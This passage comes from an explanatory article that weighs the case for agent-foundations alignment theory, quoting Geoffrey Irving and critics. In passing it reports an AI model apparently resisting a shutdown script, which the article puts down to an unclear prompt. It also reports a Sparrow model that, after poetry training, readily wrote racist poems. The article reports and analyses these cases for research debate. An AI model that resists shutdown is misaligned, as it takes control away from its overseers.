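Irving gave 80,000 Hours several reasons for the investment. Companies can test their methods only on today's models, and he doesn't trust those results to predict how systems far beyond human ability will behave. At Google DeepMind he had worked on Sparrow, a model that learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. A mathematical model, however, can describe a stronger system before anyone builds it. He added that the companies do hardly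 any theory, and that AI systems may speed it up because a computer can check proofs.

Those reasons support theory in general more strongly than agent foundations in particular. Checking that a proof is valid doesn't confirm that its definitions describe the systems people are worried about. Critics can also reasonably point out that practical methods such as training on human feedback came from elsewhere, and that modern language models don't much resemble the tidy agents of the early papers. Gavin, a compiler of a 2023 index of alignment research, wrote that the live agendas had changed completely in five years, which is little time for a slow mathematical programme to show results.

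Defenders reply that the questions have become more pressing even if the early answers were impractical. According to Irving, OpenAI trains its models to be more deferential to people than Anthropic's models are, so companies are already making choices about corrigibility without an agreed theory of it. The case of Gemini and the shutdown script supports both sides, because the behaviour looked like what Soares and colleagues had feared but came from an unclear prompt.

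Agent foundations therefore has a mixed record. Its work on shutdown has moved closer to systems that people can train, but logical induction, though it solved a real problem, has not yet brought a safe agent any nearer. Defenders of the wider programme could make it easier to judge by using their theory to predict one behaviour in a trained model that no one would expect from companies' current methods.
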